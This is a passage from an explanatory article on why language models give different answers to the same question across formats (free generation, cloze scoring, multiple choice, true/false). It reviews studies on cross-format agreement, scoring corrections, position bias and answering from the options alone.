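# Why language models answer the same question differently in different formats

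## What counts as the same question in a different format?

The same question can reach a language model in several formats. A user may ask it openly, a test may list four options, and another program may supply an answer for the model to judge. The model's answers often differ between formats, even when the fact at issue stays the same. This matters for testing because the standard tests of what models know are largely multiple choice, but users rarely ask questions that way, as Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. It also matters for interpreting the answers. If a model writes "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia but picks "Sydney" from a list, it is unclear which answer reflects what it knows.

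A format is a way of requesting an answer. The table puts the Australian example to a model in five formats.

| Format | What the prompt contains | What the researcher reads off |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation | "What is the capital of Australia?" | The answer the model writes |
| Cloze scoring | "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Answer:", followed by one candidate city at a time | The probability of each city as a continuation |
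| Multiple choice | The question, then "A. Sydney B. Canberra C. Melbourne D. Perth. Answer:" | The label (A, B, C or D) that the model picks |
| Verification | "The capital of Australia is Canberra. True or false?" | The verdict |
| Probability | The same claim, with a request for a verdict or for a percentage | The probability on the word "True", known as P(True), or the percentage the model writes |

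### From prompt to answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives a probability to every token that could come next. It answers a question by continuing the text. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species? A:" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and once "Charles" is in the text, to "Darwin".

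A decoding method turns a model's probabilities into words. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step and gives the same answer each time. Random sampling draws each token according to its probability. If "Canberra" has a probability of 70% and "Sydney" 25%, greedy decoding always produces "Canberra", while sampling produces "Sydney" about one time in four. A model can therefore give different answers to the same question within a single format, and a comparison between formats has to allow for that.

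What counts as a format also depends on how the model was trained. A base model has only learned to predict text, so researchers usually prompt it with a few solved examples and an "Answer:" at the end to make clear what kind of text should follow. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained on questions and instructions paired with responses, so a plain question is enough. Many current models have also been trained on reasoning problems and write out their working before they answer, which makes the order of working and answer part of the format. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, noticed that models tended to choose "True" or "False" before they had solved the problem, and added a second version of the prompt that told the model to solve it first, which a human reader would hardly call a different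 question.

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text (one head might link a verb's object back to the verb), and a feed-forward block, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. A position's list at a given layer is its hidden state. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden state at the last layer.

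### What the scores measure

Free generation looks like the simplest format, but someone has to decide whether "Canberra, in the ACT" counts as correct. Cloze scoring avoids that judgment and brings in other choices. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write the basic score of an answer *a* to a question *x* as a sum over its tokens:

score(*a*) = Σ log P(token | *x*, earlier tokens of *a*)

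In an invented example, a model asked for the capital of Australia gives Sydney a probability of 0.30 after "Answer:", Canberra 0.25, Melbourne 0.04 and Perth 0.01. Plain cloze scoring picks Sydney. But "Sydney" is a common word and may be fairly likely whatever the question. A usual correction divides each answer's probability by its probability without the question. If that is 0.02 for Sydney and 0.002 for Canberra, the ratios are 15 and 125, so the corrected score picks Canberra even though the model is the same. Another correction divides an answer's total log-probability by its length in tokens, since every extra token lowers the total.

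By the same numbers, Canberra has a probability of 0.25 on its own, but 0.25 / 0.60, or about 42%, as a share of the total for the four listed cities. The remaining 0.40 is on other continuations, some of which may be correct answers in different words, such as "The capital is Canberra". *Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes this problem in general terms. Many strings can express one idea, so the probability of a string is not the same as the probability of the idea. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) makes the related point that cloze scoring mixes up how likely a text is as an answer with how likely it is as ordinary language.

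With labeled options, the model can compare the candidates, and a single letter stands for each. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluation, compares this to how people take such tests. But the model also has to match the right letter to the right city, and the order of the options can affect the result. Order can't matter in cloze scoring because, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out, the model never sees the alternatives. Qian and colleagues also test a hybrid, which lists the options without letters and scores their full text.

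These decisions can change practical conclusions. When Qian and colleagues scored six Norwegian models under two setups, the final rankings were largely reversed. The setups differed in format, length correction and three other scoring choices, so format alone may not explain the reversal.

The last row of the table holds two separate quantities. P(True) is read directly from the next-token probabilities. A written "90%" is generated like any other text, so it doesn't have to equal P(True).

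### When two prompts ask the same thing

The five prompts about Australia concern one fact, but they do not require the same amount of information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* separates which-questions ("Who shot J.R.?"), where the possible answers may be unlimited, from whether-questions, which present a finite set of answers. "Does Jones live in Italy, in Spain, or in Germany?" presupposes, on its usual reading, that Jones lives in one of the three. A multiple-choice item likewise presupposes that one of its options is correct, so a question about Australia's capital that lists only Sydney, Melbourne and Perth is faulty, even though the open version is fine.

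The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has argued that knowing whether the cat is on the mat or in the garage differs from knowing where the cat is, although in both cases one knows that the cat is on the mat. Others dispute how deep the difference goes, but it matters for testing, because a model can pick Canberra over three other cities when it has some reason to rule those three out.

A full answer to an open question usually settles the narrower versions, but a correct choice from a list doesn't settle the open question. Someone who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra can find it in a list and reject "Sydney". If a model is right on the list and wrong in free generation, the reason may be that choosing from the list requires less knowledge. That can't explain why a model would be right in free generation and wrong on the list.

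Verification requires even less, since a true/false item tests only one proposition. A model that accepts "Canberra" as Australia's capital might also accept "Sydney", and it can reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one. In experiments by Song and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly rejected wrong answers to 97% of a set of school mathematics problems, but its working was fully correct on only 79%. The wrong answers were random numbers with the right number of digits, which a rough estimate would often rule out.

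Some multiple-choice questions have no open version. The screening prompt in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) rejects questions that contain "which of the following", "EXCEPT" or "all of the above", and questions that ask which option "best describes" something, because the answer depends on the other options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) used a cruder method, searching the text for such phrases and requiring each question to end in a period or a question mark. This cut MMLU-Pro, a widely used test, from 12,032 questions to 7,130.

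Liu and colleagues went further, and their procedure shows how much care matched items need. They began with 80,694 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. Four language models judged whether each one would work as an open question, as a true/false statement and as a sentence with a blank to fill in (a kind of free generation, though it resembles cloze scoring). They kept the 30,669 questions that at least three of the four models approved. Language models then wrote three wordings of each question in each format. Two other models reviewed every rewrite, and another model settled ties. Only 11,842 questions, about 15% of the original pool, had a full set of acceptable versions and were kept.

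Human annotators checked a sample and judged that the rewrites kept the meaning 98% of the time and the answer 92% of the time. Those rates are good for automatic rewriting, but a faulty rewrite can make a consistent model look inconsistent. The questions left after filtering also have short, unique answers, so results on them may not carry over to questions about the best explanation or the main cause of something.

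### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right in one format. Agreement is the share on which it gives the same answer in two formats. Equal accuracies do not imply agreement. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two formats and gets 60 right in each:

| | Multiple choice right | Multiple choice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Free generation right** | 40 | 20 |
| **Free generation wrong** | 20 | 20 |

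The model scores 60% in both formats, but on 40 of the 100 questions it is right in one format and wrong in the other. With the same two scores, that number could range from 0 to 80. In general, for accuracies *a* and *b*, the share of such questions lies between |*a* − *b*| and the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*. If success in one format were independent of success in the other, the expected number would be 48.

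Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems six patient cases, each once as multiple choice and once as a free response. Of the 42 pairs of answers, 8 passed as multiple choice and 12 as free response, but only 2 passed in both formats. Six passed only as multiple choice, 10 only as free response, and 24 in neither, so the verdict differed between formats in 16 pairs. Sharma and colleagues conclude that format has a real effect. The design does not quite establish this, because each system saw each version only once, and two runs of the same version might also have produced some different verdicts. The graders also failed a correct choice if the reasoning behind it was bad, so the multiple-choice verdicts measure more than the option picked.

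Tables that record only whether each answer was right or wrong also can't show whether two wrong answers agree. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model that writes "Melbourne" and then picks "Sydney" has disagreed with itself, but it is counted in the same cell as a model that gives "Sydney" both times. Measuring agreement properly requires comparing the answers themselves. This is harder with verification questions, because a model that rejects "Canberra" has not named an alternative.

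To compare more than two formats, Liu and colleagues divide the number of questions a model solves in all four of their formats by the number it solves in at least one. A question is solved in a format if the model gets at least two of its three wordings right, so a single slip does not make it a failure. Guessing can still inflate the divisor, because a model that flipped a coin for each true/false wording would solve about half the questions in that format, and each of those would count as a question the model can answer.

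### Three accounts of disagreement

Suppose the items match well, but a model still writes "Canberra" in free generation and picks "Sydney" from a list. There are three main explanations. Each could be right for some facts or some pairs of formats, but they lead to different expectations.

On the separate-stores account, different formats draw on different stored information about the same fact. A model might, for instance, have learned that Canberra is Australia's capital from encyclopedia prose and again from exam questions, without connecting the two. If so, when a researcher alters the information behind the written answer so that the model writes "Melbourne", its multiple-choice answer should stay the same, even if both formats gave steady answers before. If both formats draw on a single store, the multiple-choice answer should change too.

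On the unequal-access account, the model stores the fact once, and some formats retrieve it more reliably than others. Liu and colleagues describe their results as a problem of access to knowledge, although the scores for each format could look the same under the other accounts. The unequal-access account specifically predicts cases where a fact is missing from the hidden states under one format and returns when the prompt adds a cue, with no new training. If that format used a separate store that lacked the fact, a cue could not bring it back, and if every format retrieved the fact equally well, it would not have been missing.

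The answering-stage account holds that every format retrieves the same information, and that answers differ because of noise and bias in turning it into a response after retrieval. The correct answer should then be present in the hidden states, or in the written working, even when the final response is wrong. Song and colleagues found cases in which a model did a valid calculation and then chose the wrong option. They also found that one model, Gemma 7B, leaned strongly toward "True". It was right on 98% of the mathematics items when the correct verdict was "True" and on 10% when it was "False". Their problems were ones that a model has to work out, so the results bear more on how models respond than on how they recall facts. A lean toward "True" could also arise from failed retrieval, because a model that had retrieved nothing would still have to give one of the two answers and could default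 to "True".

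## How often do answers change with the format?

When researchers put matched questions to a language model in two formats, the model is right in one and wrong in the other on roughly a quarter to two fifths of them. The share rises with more formats. One small model, tested in four formats, was right in some and wrong in others on nearly two thirds of the questions. These figures depend on what the researchers count as a change.

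### One question in four formats

Liu and colleagues took their 11,842 matched questions from six exam-style tests and set aside 2,366 for testing. One question gives a small open economy's national income, consumption, government spending and investment formula, along with the world interest rate, and asks for its net exports. The multiple-choice version offers 50, −50, 150 and −150. The true/false version asks whether net exports are −50, and the open version asks for the figure. The answer takes a few steps of arithmetic, so the corpus tests reasoning as well as recall.

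A program extracts the letter or verdict from answers in the two closed formats. Three language models judge each fill-in or open answer, and the majority decides. Automatic scoring matched human judgment on 95% of a sample of 200 responses.

Before any further training, the study's main model, the nine-billion-parameter GLM4-9B, solved 63% of the questions as true/false statements, 48% as multiple choice, 27% as open questions and 25% as fill-ins. It solved 77% in at least one format (Liu and colleagues call this pass@4) and 12% in all four (pass^4). Their measure of robustness is the second figure divided by the first, or 16%.

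That ratio looks very low, partly because of arithmetic. A model that solves 25% of the fill-ins can't solve more than 25% of the questions in all four formats. The four accuracies also determine the totals in two extreme cases. In the first, success in each format is independent of success in the others. In the second, if the model solves a question in one format, it also solves it in every easier format.

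| GLM4-9B | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes unconnected (calculated) | 89% | 2% | 2% |
| Observed | 77% | 12% | 16% |
| Successes fully nested (calculated) | 63% | 25% | 40% |

The observed figures lie between the extremes. Some overlap is expected whatever causes the disagreement, because an easy question tends to be easy in every format. But the nesting is incomplete. GLM4-9B solved 25% of the questions as fill-ins but only 12% in all four formats, so it failed some other version of about half the questions it could fill in. Differences in the knowledge required can't explain a failure on the true/false or multiple-choice version, but some of the failures may have been on the open version, and the totals don't separate these cases.

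Faulty rewrites and occasional scoring errors add to the count, and they have a larger effect when the model must answer a question correctly in all four formats. Correcting for guessing would lower the 77%. Fine-tuning on all four formats raised the model's low all-format score to 20%.

### One fact in a short answer and a long one

Answers can also change within free generation. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters for the same facts one at a time and five at a time. They used 600 Wikipedia articles, half among the most viewed in their categories and half among the least viewed. From each article, a language model wrote five short questions and one long question that covered all five. For the Punic Wars, the short questions include when the first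 war took place and which powers fought, and the long question asks the model to discuss the wars by covering all five points. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions by hand and found problems with 77.

The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain any differences in their answers, but different wording can still change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers, and its grades matched a human annotator's on 92% of the short answers and 95% of the long ones.

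Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in each form, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. Alignment, the share of facts on which a model is right both times or wrong both times, was 73–78% for almost every model. On the other 22–27% of facts, the model was right in only one form, more often the short one.

Alignment compares only whether each answer is correct, so a model that gives two different wrong dates for the First Punic War counts as aligned on that fact. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues chose this measure to separate gaps in knowledge (wrong both times) from failures of retrieval (wrong once). But it discards useful information about where the answers come from. A model that gives the same wrong date in both forms has probably retrieved something stable, while one that gives two different wrong dates may be guessing.

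Shared errors also make up much of the alignment. A signed version of the measure scores a fact +1 if the model is right both times, −1 if it is wrong both times and 0 if the two answers differ. The models' averages ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, so every model was wrong both times more often than it was right both times, though the difference was tiny for the model at −0.01.

In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once puts a growing load on retrieval. That may be part of the reason, but if it were the whole reason, models should get the first fact in a long answer right about as often as a fact requested alone. Most models scored between 30% and 50% on questions asked alone, so the first question on each topic is probably easier than the others. Comparing each position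 with the same questions asked alone would show how much of the decline is due to the long answer.

The results on runs of right and wrong answers have a similar weakness. After four correct facts in a row, the chance of getting the next one right was 57%, against a baseline of 30%. After three errors in a row, it was 24%, down from 45%. An early mistake may well lead to later ones, but half the topics were obscure, and a run of errors is also a sign that the model knows little about the topic. In that case, the next answer would probably be wrong anyway.

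### Does agreement grow with model size?

The two studies seem to conflict on model size. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that the level of alignment is built into current language models and doesn't improve with scale. Liu and colleagues found that the larger model in each of two families was much more robust across formats.

| Model | Parameters | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Ratio |
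|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 67% | 7% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 74% | 15% | 21% |
| GLM4-9B | 9 billion | 77% | 12% | 16% |
| GLM4-32B | 32 billion | 90% | 26% | 29% |

Most of the conflict comes from the measures. Alignment counts facts that a model gets wrong in both forms as agreement, while the ratio used by Liu and colleagues leaves them out. That ratio divides the facts a model gets right in both forms by those it gets right in at least one. Suppose two models both have an alignment of 75%, but one has a signed score of −0.51 and the other −0.01, the two ends of the range that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found. The first model is right in both forms on 12% of the facts and wrong in both on 63%. The second is right in both on 37% and wrong in both on 38%. Their ratios are 32% and 60%. A model can therefore learn many more facts, and look nearly twice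 as robust by the ratio, while its alignment stays the same.

The two studies also cover different model sizes. The largest model in the alignment study has 12 billion parameters, while the gains in the other study appear between 8 and 70 billion and between 9 and 32 billion. Both sets of results could therefore be right even if the studies had used the same measure.

Neither measure shows whether bigger models are less sensitive to format. The ratio tends to rise with accuracy even when success in one format is independent of success in the others. With four independent formats, a model that is right half the time in each has a ratio of 7%, and one that is right 80% of the time has a ratio of 41%. Liu and colleagues compare model sizes using the three summary figures, without the accuracy in each format, so it is hard to say how much of the larger models' advantage comes from higher accuracy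 alone. One comparison across model families suggests that some of it doesn't. Llama-3.1-70B solved 74% of questions in at least one format and 15% in all four, compared with 77% and 12% for GLM4-9B. Higher accuracy in every format would have raised both numbers, so the larger model's successes must overlap more. The two models had different makers and training, so size may not be the reason.

### Results on frontier models

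There are fewer matched results on frontier models, and most of them are less complete. The largest set comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), who tested 13 models, from Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. Two give the model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, once to be continued and once with a question at the end. They count a fact as encoded if the model answers either one correctly in more than half of its gradable responses, out of eight attempts. Four more questions ask for the fact without the passage, two directly (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The model counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. The last four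 are multiple choice.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts by this standard, but without written reasoning before the answer, they failed to recall 25–33% of them. Larger models encoded more facts but did not necessarily recall them better. Calderon and colleagues conclude that frontier models' factual errors now come mostly from failures to access encoded facts. This is a behavioural version of the unequal-access account. It is supported by the finding that, when the models could reason first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

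However, the encoding standard is easier to meet than the recall standard, and that alone could produce much of the gap. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each question about a fact, regardless of format and of how it did on the others, it would pass at least one of the two encoding questions 99% of the time but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. At 80%, the figures would be 96% and 41%. So if a model were modestly more likely to pass questions about well-known facts than obscure ones, the difference would look small on encoding and large on recall, which is the pattern that Calderon and colleagues found for popularity. Real questions about one fact are not independent, so the unequal standards probably explain only part of the gap.

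The result on reversed questions is safer to rely on because it compares direct and reversed questions within the same format. The models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could pick it from a list. If the models had not stored the reversed form, they should have done worse on reversed questions with a list too.

Several other studies compare only accuracy in the two formats. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), eleven frontier models answered questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, first with the options and then without them. Mean accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. A 15-point drop means that at least 15% of answers changed from right to wrong, and perhaps many more did.

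In the same work, 79 questions had complete results for a pool of 18 models. All 18 failed the open versions of 10 questions, but there were almost no multiple-choice versions that all 18 failed. Guessing could explain much of this difference. If eleven models chose at random among four options, all of them would be wrong on only about 4% of the questions.

News questions show a similar loss. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares six chatbots' answers to 150 questions from a single day in April 2026, each asked with five options and with none, for 850 pairs of answers. The gap in favour of multiple choice was about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro, 13% for Grok 4, 15% for GPT-5 and 22% for the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. The chatbots search the web before they answer, so the gap reflects what they find as well as what they remember.

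Models score higher with multiple choice on some tests and lower on others. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), five models scored 9 points higher with answer options on 50 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style knowledge test. On 60 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, they scored 3 to 9 points higher without options, possibly because the options included common misconceptions. On ten factual questions about AI, the formats differed by one point, but ten questions are far too few to show that the formats are equivalent.

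The best source for results on single questions rather than averages tests a different skill. *LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested audio-capable models on 1,080 questions about recordings of ten minutes to over two hours, with each question in both multiple-choice and open form. Across five closed models, three from Google's Gemini line and two from Alibaba's Qwen line, the model passed both versions in 21% of pairs, failed both in 15%, passed only the multiple-choice version in 19%, and passed only the open version in 6%. The researchers set aside the other 39%, in which the open answer earned only partial credit. In about two in five of the remaining pairs, the verdict changed with the format.

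The cases behind these numbers include failures in both formats. When asked when the first customer testimonial began, all five models picked the right time, 08:12, from four options, but none could state it without them. In another case, all five gave the right summary in their own words, but four then chose a more dramatic option over it. The answers to these questions are in the recording, so a failure may come from listening. The detailed grading of open answers is also stricter than matching a letter, but this can't explain the second case, since those four models had already given the right answer.

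The comparison by Sharma and colleagues is the most recent and the smallest, and its systems include ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The verdict changed with the format in 16 of 42 pairs, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that the true rate is between 25% and 53%. Their interval treats the pairs as independent, although they come from only six cases. Six of the 16 changes come from one case, a degenerative condition of the neck, on which one system passed the multiple-choice version and all seven passed the free response. Across all six cases, 10 changes favoured free response and 6 favoured multiple choice. Without the neck case, 10 of 35 verdicts changed, 4 in favour of free response and 6 in favour of multiple choice.

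The physicians' notes suggest two reasons for the changes. In free response, a system can pass by mentioning every reasonable plan, while a forced choice exposes this hedging. But the options seem to have helped on a film with two leg injuries, where four systems picked the right answer from the list and only two gave an acceptable answer without it.

Some of the changes may have little to do with format. On a pelvic injury, DeepSeek's system passed only the free-response version, and in the multiple-choice version it responded that nobody had uploaded the CT scan. Systems also gave different answers to the same case on different dates, including the multiple-choice version of the film with two injuries. Sharma and colleagues plan to use repeated runs in the next version of the test, which would help separate this variation from the effect of format.

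## Why does a list of options change the answer?

Adding options to a question narrows it down, but it also has other effects, some of which help a model and some of which hinder it. The same list can therefore raise one model's score and lower another's.

### Synonyms in cloze scoring

In cloze scoring, probability on other wordings of the right answer doesn't count. *Surface Form Competition* gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only "whirlpool bath" makes sense, but a model is more likely to write "bathtub", which isn't on the list, so "puddle" can get the highest score. This effect, called surface form competition, lowers accuracy relative to free generation, where a grader would accept "bathtub".

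The proposed correction is the ratio that picked Canberra in the Australian example. Its logarithm is the option's pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the question:

PMI = log [ P(option | question) / P(option | neutral prompt) ]

The neutral prompt is a short string such as "the answer is:", which leads up to an answer without asking anything. Suppose a model puts 0.50 on "bathtub" and gives three of the listed options these invented probabilities:

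| Option | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Ratio | PMI (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whirlpool bath | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 40 | 3.7 |
| Puddle | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Cup | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

Plain cloze scoring picks "puddle" and PMI picks "whirlpool bath". PMI works because a rare wording is unlikely after both prompts, so its rarity cancels out. It doesn't add the probability of "bathtub" to the right option. The result depends heavily on the neutral prompt. If "puddle" had a probability of 0.001 there instead of 0.005, its ratio would be 50 and PMI would pick it too. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that an option that answers many different questions has a high probability after the neutral prompt, so PMI lowers its score even when it is right.

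The results for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) show when the correction helps. Guessing would score about 25% on each of these tests.

| Test | Neutral prompt only | Plain probability | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 11% | 33% | 58% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 23% | 40% | 46% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 36% | 74% | 63% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 44% | 58% | 54% |

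The "neutral prompt only" column gives the accuracy of picking the most likely option without reading the question. On OpenBookQA this did much worse than guessing, so common phrases were misleading and PMI helped by discounting them. On HellaSwag the most likely ending was often right even without the passage, so PMI discarded a useful cue. Dividing by length worked better there than either method, at 77%. A gain from PMI therefore shows that common phrases were misleading the model, but not necessarily that synonyms were splitting the probability.

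The researchers also tried to remove the competition between wordings. COPA, a test of cause and effect, includes questions such as whether the bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. They reversed these items so that the model scored the same string, "the bar closed", after each option. Different wordings can't compete in this version because the scored text never changes. In one example, replacing "3 AM" with "3:30 AM" lowered the option's log-probability from about −16 to −20 in the original version, but the reversed score stayed at about −12.

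Reversing the items barely raised GPT-3's accuracy, though it should have if competition had been holding plain scoring back. The smallest of four sizes scored 68% on both the original and reversed items, and the largest scored 85% on the original items and 84% on the reversed ones. With PMI, the same two models scored 74% and 89% on the original items. The researchers conclude that competition is the main reason plain scoring does worse, and they note that the reversed sentences are less natural, which could hide a gain. Still, something other than competition probably accounts for part of PMI's advantage.

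Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to calculate the largest effect competition could have. They add up the model's probability on the listed options and subtract the total from 1. The remainder is the most probability that synonyms could have. If it is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, synonyms can't change the winner. With 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so synonyms can't change the result. In the earlier Australian example, Sydney led Canberra by 0.05 and the remainder was 0.40, so synonyms could have reversed it.

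One study compared three prompts on six models available by early 2023: the question alone, the question with an unlabeled list of options, and the question with a labeled list. With one solved example in the prompt, the labeled list led every model to put nearly all its probability on the options. For instruction-tuned models that saw the options and two examples, competition between different wordings of the same answer could have changed at most 5% of predictions.

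Accuracy did not rise to match the probability on the options. Two base models, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, did best with the question alone, when they put the least probability on the options. Two models with further training, FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, needed the list to do well, and PMI generally lowered their scores. Listing the options solves the problem of synonyms, but whether it improves a model's accuracy depends on how well the model handles a list.

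### Matching an answer to a label

How well models handle labeled options depends on the kind of question. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared labeled options with cloze scoring on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, without solved examples. These are average accuracies on four of their eight tests:

| Test | Labeled options | Cloze scoring |
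|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 74% | 44% |
| MMLU | 64% | 40% |
| PIQA (physical common sense, two options) | 60% | 78% |
| HellaSwag | 34% | 71% |

The models did far better on knowledge questions when they answered with a label than when they were scored on the probability of each answer, but far worse on tests that ask for a continuation. On HellaSwag, they scored only 9 points above guessing with labels, although their probabilities favored the right ending 71% of the time. Some of that 71% may come from right endings that sound likely even without the passage, as they did to GPT-3, but the labels made even that cue hard to use. Lee and colleagues suggest that models trained to continue text are better suited to scoring continuations. Solved examples narrowed the gaps, but the weaker format often still scored lower even with ten of them.

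*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) also tests free generation, using medical questions. It collected 3,154 four-option questions from medical exams and MMLU, and used GPT-4.1 to rewrite each as an open question. Eleven models answered the open version, the original list and several altered lists. The table gives accuracy for six of the models, averaged over the three sources of questions.

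| Model | Open question | Original options | Letters removed | Right answer always D | Right answer replaced by "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 86% | 91% | 89% | 90% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 89% | 86% | 88% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 82% | 81% | 84% | 42% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 73% | 64% | 54% | 64% | 36% |
| MedGemma 4B | 70% | 65% | 60% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68% | 56% | 54% | 53% | 15% |

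All five larger models in the study scored 2 to 5 points higher with the original options, while all six smaller ones, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored 5 to 12 points higher on the open questions.

Labels do not seem to have held the smaller models back. Removing the letters and asking for the text of the chosen option lowered their scores, and replacing the letters with Roman numerals changed their scores by about a point at most. This result differs from the HellaSwag one, probably because the medical models wrote out their reasoning before naming an option, while the models tested by Lee and colleagues had to give a letter immediately.

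Some larger models were more sensitive to the labels. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 91% to 81% with Roman numerals as labels, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not fall. The options and their order had not changed, so the loss must come from handling the labels or from errors in extracting the answer from the response. Label matching can therefore lower accuracy relative to free generation, but how much depends on the model and on whether it reasons first. *MCQFormatBench* (Takizawa, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2025), which broke the process of answering into steps, also found that nine models, including Llama 3 70B, were not robust to changes in multiple-choice format.

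### Preferences for positions

A model may also favor an option because of its position in the list. In *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) put the correct answer at D in every question and then swapped options A and B. Since both were wrong, the swap should not have affected a model that knew the answer.

On Chinese questions about maternity and infant care, GPT-3.5 chose the first option in 41% of its wrong answers. After the first two options were swapped, that share rose to 83%. If the model had a fixed preference for the first place, the share would have stayed the same. If it had a fixed preference for particular content, the share would have moved to 33%, which was the second option's share before the swap. Position and content, and perhaps the letters, must therefore have acted together. On grade-school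 science questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by 15 points after the swap, even though the right answer stayed in place.

This preference raises accuracy when the right answer is in a position the model often picks and lowers it when the answer is in one it rarely picks. With the answer always at D, GPT-3.5 scored 20% on the infant-care questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 was much steadier, and the swap made no statistically significant difference to its answers on two of the four tests.

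These were 2023 models. In the medical study, moving the right answer to D lowered GPT-5-mini's and Gemini's scores by less than a point and raised Llama 3.3 70B's slightly. Several of the smaller models lost 3 to 5 points. Position therefore still affects weaker models, but too little to explain why they scored 5 to 12 points lower with options than without.

### Choosing the least wrong option

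Rejecting wrong options raises accuracy relative to free generation, but only if the right answer is on the list. Cocchieri and colleagues tested models without the right answer by replacing it with "None of the provided options". A model that knows the answer should notice it is missing.

The models often chose a wrong option instead of "none". GPT-5-mini answered 86% of the open questions correctly but picked "none" on only 64%. So on at least 22% of the questions, it gave a correct answer in its own words but chose a wrong option from the list. MedGemma, the medical version of Gemma, answered 70% of the open questions correctly and picked "none" on 6%.

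The test has some weaknesses. When a question asks for the most appropriate treatment, removing the best option may still leave a defensible one. The larger models that reason by default were also not told when to choose "none", while the others were. But MedGemma had that instruction and still chose "none" on only 6% of questions. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that its medical training may have taught it that one of the listed answers is always correct.

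### Answering without the question

Models can also pick the right option without seeing the question. When Cocchieri and colleagues gave three models only the options, GPT-5-mini was right 46% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, 41%. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models still scored between 41% and 45% when the right answer was always D, so a preference for a position can't be the main reason they did better than guessing.

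The cause of the models' success is hard to identify because the prompt included a statement that they had been trained on the test and an instruction to recall the answer. They may have relied partly on memory of the test and partly on patterns in how people write wrong options.

Some of the models' reasoning points to a third source, ordinary medical knowledge. From the options "foot abduction brace", "arthrodesis of the forefoot", "reassurance" and "tarsometatarsal capsulotomy", GPT-5-mini inferred that the question was probably about an infant's foot turning inward, and correctly chose reassurance. In another case it was right by luck. The hidden question asked how long alginate takes to set, and the model chose "3-4 mins" because it recalled a question about how long a muscle relaxant lasts.

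A model has no options to exploit in free generation, so this effect can only raise multiple-choice scores relative to free-generation scores. The figures don't show by how much, because a model that can work out an answer from the options alone may well know the answer to the full question too, in which case the shortcut doesn't raise its score.

### Recognizing an answer

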